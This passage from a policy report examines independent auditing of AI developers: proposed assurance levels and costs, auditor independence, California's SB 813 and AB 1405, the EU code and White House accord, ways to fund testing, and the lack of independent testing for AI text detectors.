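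| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Evasion methods that nobody yet knows about |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

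AAL-2 would do much more than AAL-1 to expose selective reporting. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and reads samples of its logs, so it may find results the company didn't publish. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had several features of AAL-2 but covered only one question.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. People who recently left the company could still help with narrow technical questions. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for an auditor that accepts easier terms.

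Brundage and colleagues also say that audit firms should not depend on one client for too much of their revenue. Other professions typically set the limit at 10 or 15%. An auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its revenue from each, and would need more than ten to get below 10%. Because few companies build leading AI models, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work.

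The plan requires someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3. It recommends no particular payment arrangement for lower levels, but calls for urgent research and progress by the end of 2026. This leaves a large gap, because developers are likely to start at the lower levels, where they may still pay their own auditors.

Independent testing has too few experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Giving ten developers six evaluators each, as Anthropic has from METR, would take 60 people, which is feasible, but auditing every company continuously for years would take far more. Brundage and colleagues think law, accounting and security firms could help meet demand at the lower levels. Some of those firms may already advise AI companies, which would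 give them conflicts of their own.

An AI developer is unlikely to send NIST a copy of its best model. Outside testers usually send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them and use them to train its model for the test. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to do this without permission, and suggest that testers add recognisable markers to the questions that would later show whether a model had been trained on them.

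A secure enclave, which is an isolated part of a computer, could protect both sides by hiding the model from the tester and the test questions from the developer. By January 2026, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A thorough audit can go out of date soon after it ends, because developers often change their models, filters and settings. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the version and settings it covers, and that it lapse or be reviewed when something important changes. This would stop a company from advertising an old result for a new product, but a company that updates its product every week might rarely have a valid certificate.

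### Government institutes, licences and pledges

Governments have tried several ways of putting outsiders in charge of testing AI developers, or at least of involving them.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Must developers take part? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff | No | Published an evaluation of AI agents in August 2026 |
| US CAISI | Government staff | No | Operating in January 2026 with far fewer resources than the UK institute |
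| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private organisations | They need not use an approved verifier | Law since 9 September 2026; auditor registry due by January 2029 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent external evaluators | Only signatories, if they can find qualified evaluators | Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta had not |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | The companies and outside auditors | No | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |

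Government institutes don't need fees from the companies they test. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, enough for dozens of AAL-2 audits if it did nothing else. But these institutes generally need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so they too have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Government testing bodies also answer to politicians. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms the White House gave AI companies in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CAISI's staff work for the same administration, which might not welcome a report that slowed a release. NIST's face recognition tests also come under the Commerce Department, but NIST sets the rules beforehand and a program generates the results, so officials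 have less room to soften them. Judging an AI safeguard takes more discretion, so an institute that does this would need stronger legal protection for its right to publish.

California's law differs from the proposal that lawmakers first debated. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have protected developers from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates.

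That immunity could have created a strong conflict of interest. If a certificate saved a developer an expected $20 million in damages and a strict verifier refused to certify its model, the developer would gain by paying a lenient verifier $2 million, far more than an ordinary audit costs. A verifier would then be in much the same position as the credit rating agency in Bolton and colleagues' model.

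Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, in September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The article doesn't mention immunity. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers, which examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The law probably wouldn't cover a test of how well a text detector catches humanized essays.

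OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. As a likely customer of the verifiers, OpenAI has an interest in how strictly the state approves them, though its support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

**The EU code** is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models, including after release, where they can find qualified ones. Qualified evaluators are in short supply, but the exception also gives a developer that would rather avoid outside evaluation a reason to set strict standards for who is qualified, and little reason to help new evaluators get started.

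The White House Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the accord included internal and external audits and that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Unless the government defines an adequate audit, each company can decide how much outside access its pledge requires, as OpenAI did with its embedded evaluators.

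### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Example | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company under test | OpenAI, which offers to pay outside evaluators | The tester wants to be hired again |
| A pool funded by a levy on companies | No AI example yet; Gujarat's auditors were paid from a central fund | Companies may influence whoever runs the pool |
| Government | AI Security Institute; NIST | Politicians control the budget and priorities |
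| Donors | METR | Donors may have opinions about AI or shares in AI companies |

It is easiest to have the tested company pay the tester, and the fee grows with the amount of work. Even on a fixed fee, the tester hopes to get next year's contract, so this arrangement works much better if someone other than the company chooses the tester.

Under **a pooled levy**, a tester's income doesn't depend on payment from the particular company it tests. If six developers each paid $1.5 million a year, the pool would have $9 million. Its managers could spend $6 million on one AAL-2 audit of each company and the rest on administration and back-checks. They would also assign the auditors, and a developer that disliked a report couldn't withhold its payment.

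Developers would then have an obvious reason to try to influence the managers. If developers appointed most of them, the managers could choose lenient auditors for everyone, much as vendors could outvote testers in AMTSO. A levy therefore needs managers whom the developers don't appoint, and a law or binding contract that makes developers pay. Developers might also object to paying for audits of smaller rivals. Charging by revenue would reduce the burden on small developers but make the pool depend more on the largest ones.

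Government funding can pay for tests that no company would buy, and it lets small companies take part for free, as they can in NIST's tests. But one election or budget dispute can change what gets tested. A fixed multi-year budget would help, as would publishing the test plan before the results are known.

Donations let METR refuse payment from developers. But donors can stop giving, and some, like Transluce's, have ties to AI companies. Donors also tend to care more about catastrophic risks than about false accusations against students, so they may never fund regular tests of text detectors.

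Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for audits. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits. But they care mainly about losses their policies cover. A detector that misses a humanized essay rarely leads to a claim, so insurers would have little reason to test for such misses.

Combining funding sources would weaken each of these conflicts. A testing body that got equal shares of its money from a levy, government and donors could survive losing any one source, though it would have to make large cuts.

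### Who tests text detectors now

No public body appears to run regular, independent tests of the commercial text detectors that schools buy. RAID comes closest, but companies run their own detectors and submit the scores. Academics and Epoch AI have run useful tests, but none has committed to repeating them on a schedule. The government institutes concentrate on AI models and their safeguards.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to independent testing. A 1% levy on GPTZero's reported $30 million in annual recurring revenue would raise $300,000, which equals the lowest estimate of the cost of an AAL-1 audit of an AI model. The 3,000 educational institutions that Superhuman reports could raise the same amount by paying $100 each.

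Universities could start independent testing without a new law. If several large ones agreed to buy only detectors that had gone through a common test, with published results and essays the companies had not seen, companies would have a commercial reason to enter and would have to let the tester use their products. The universities would still need to check that the detector their staff use is the one that passed.
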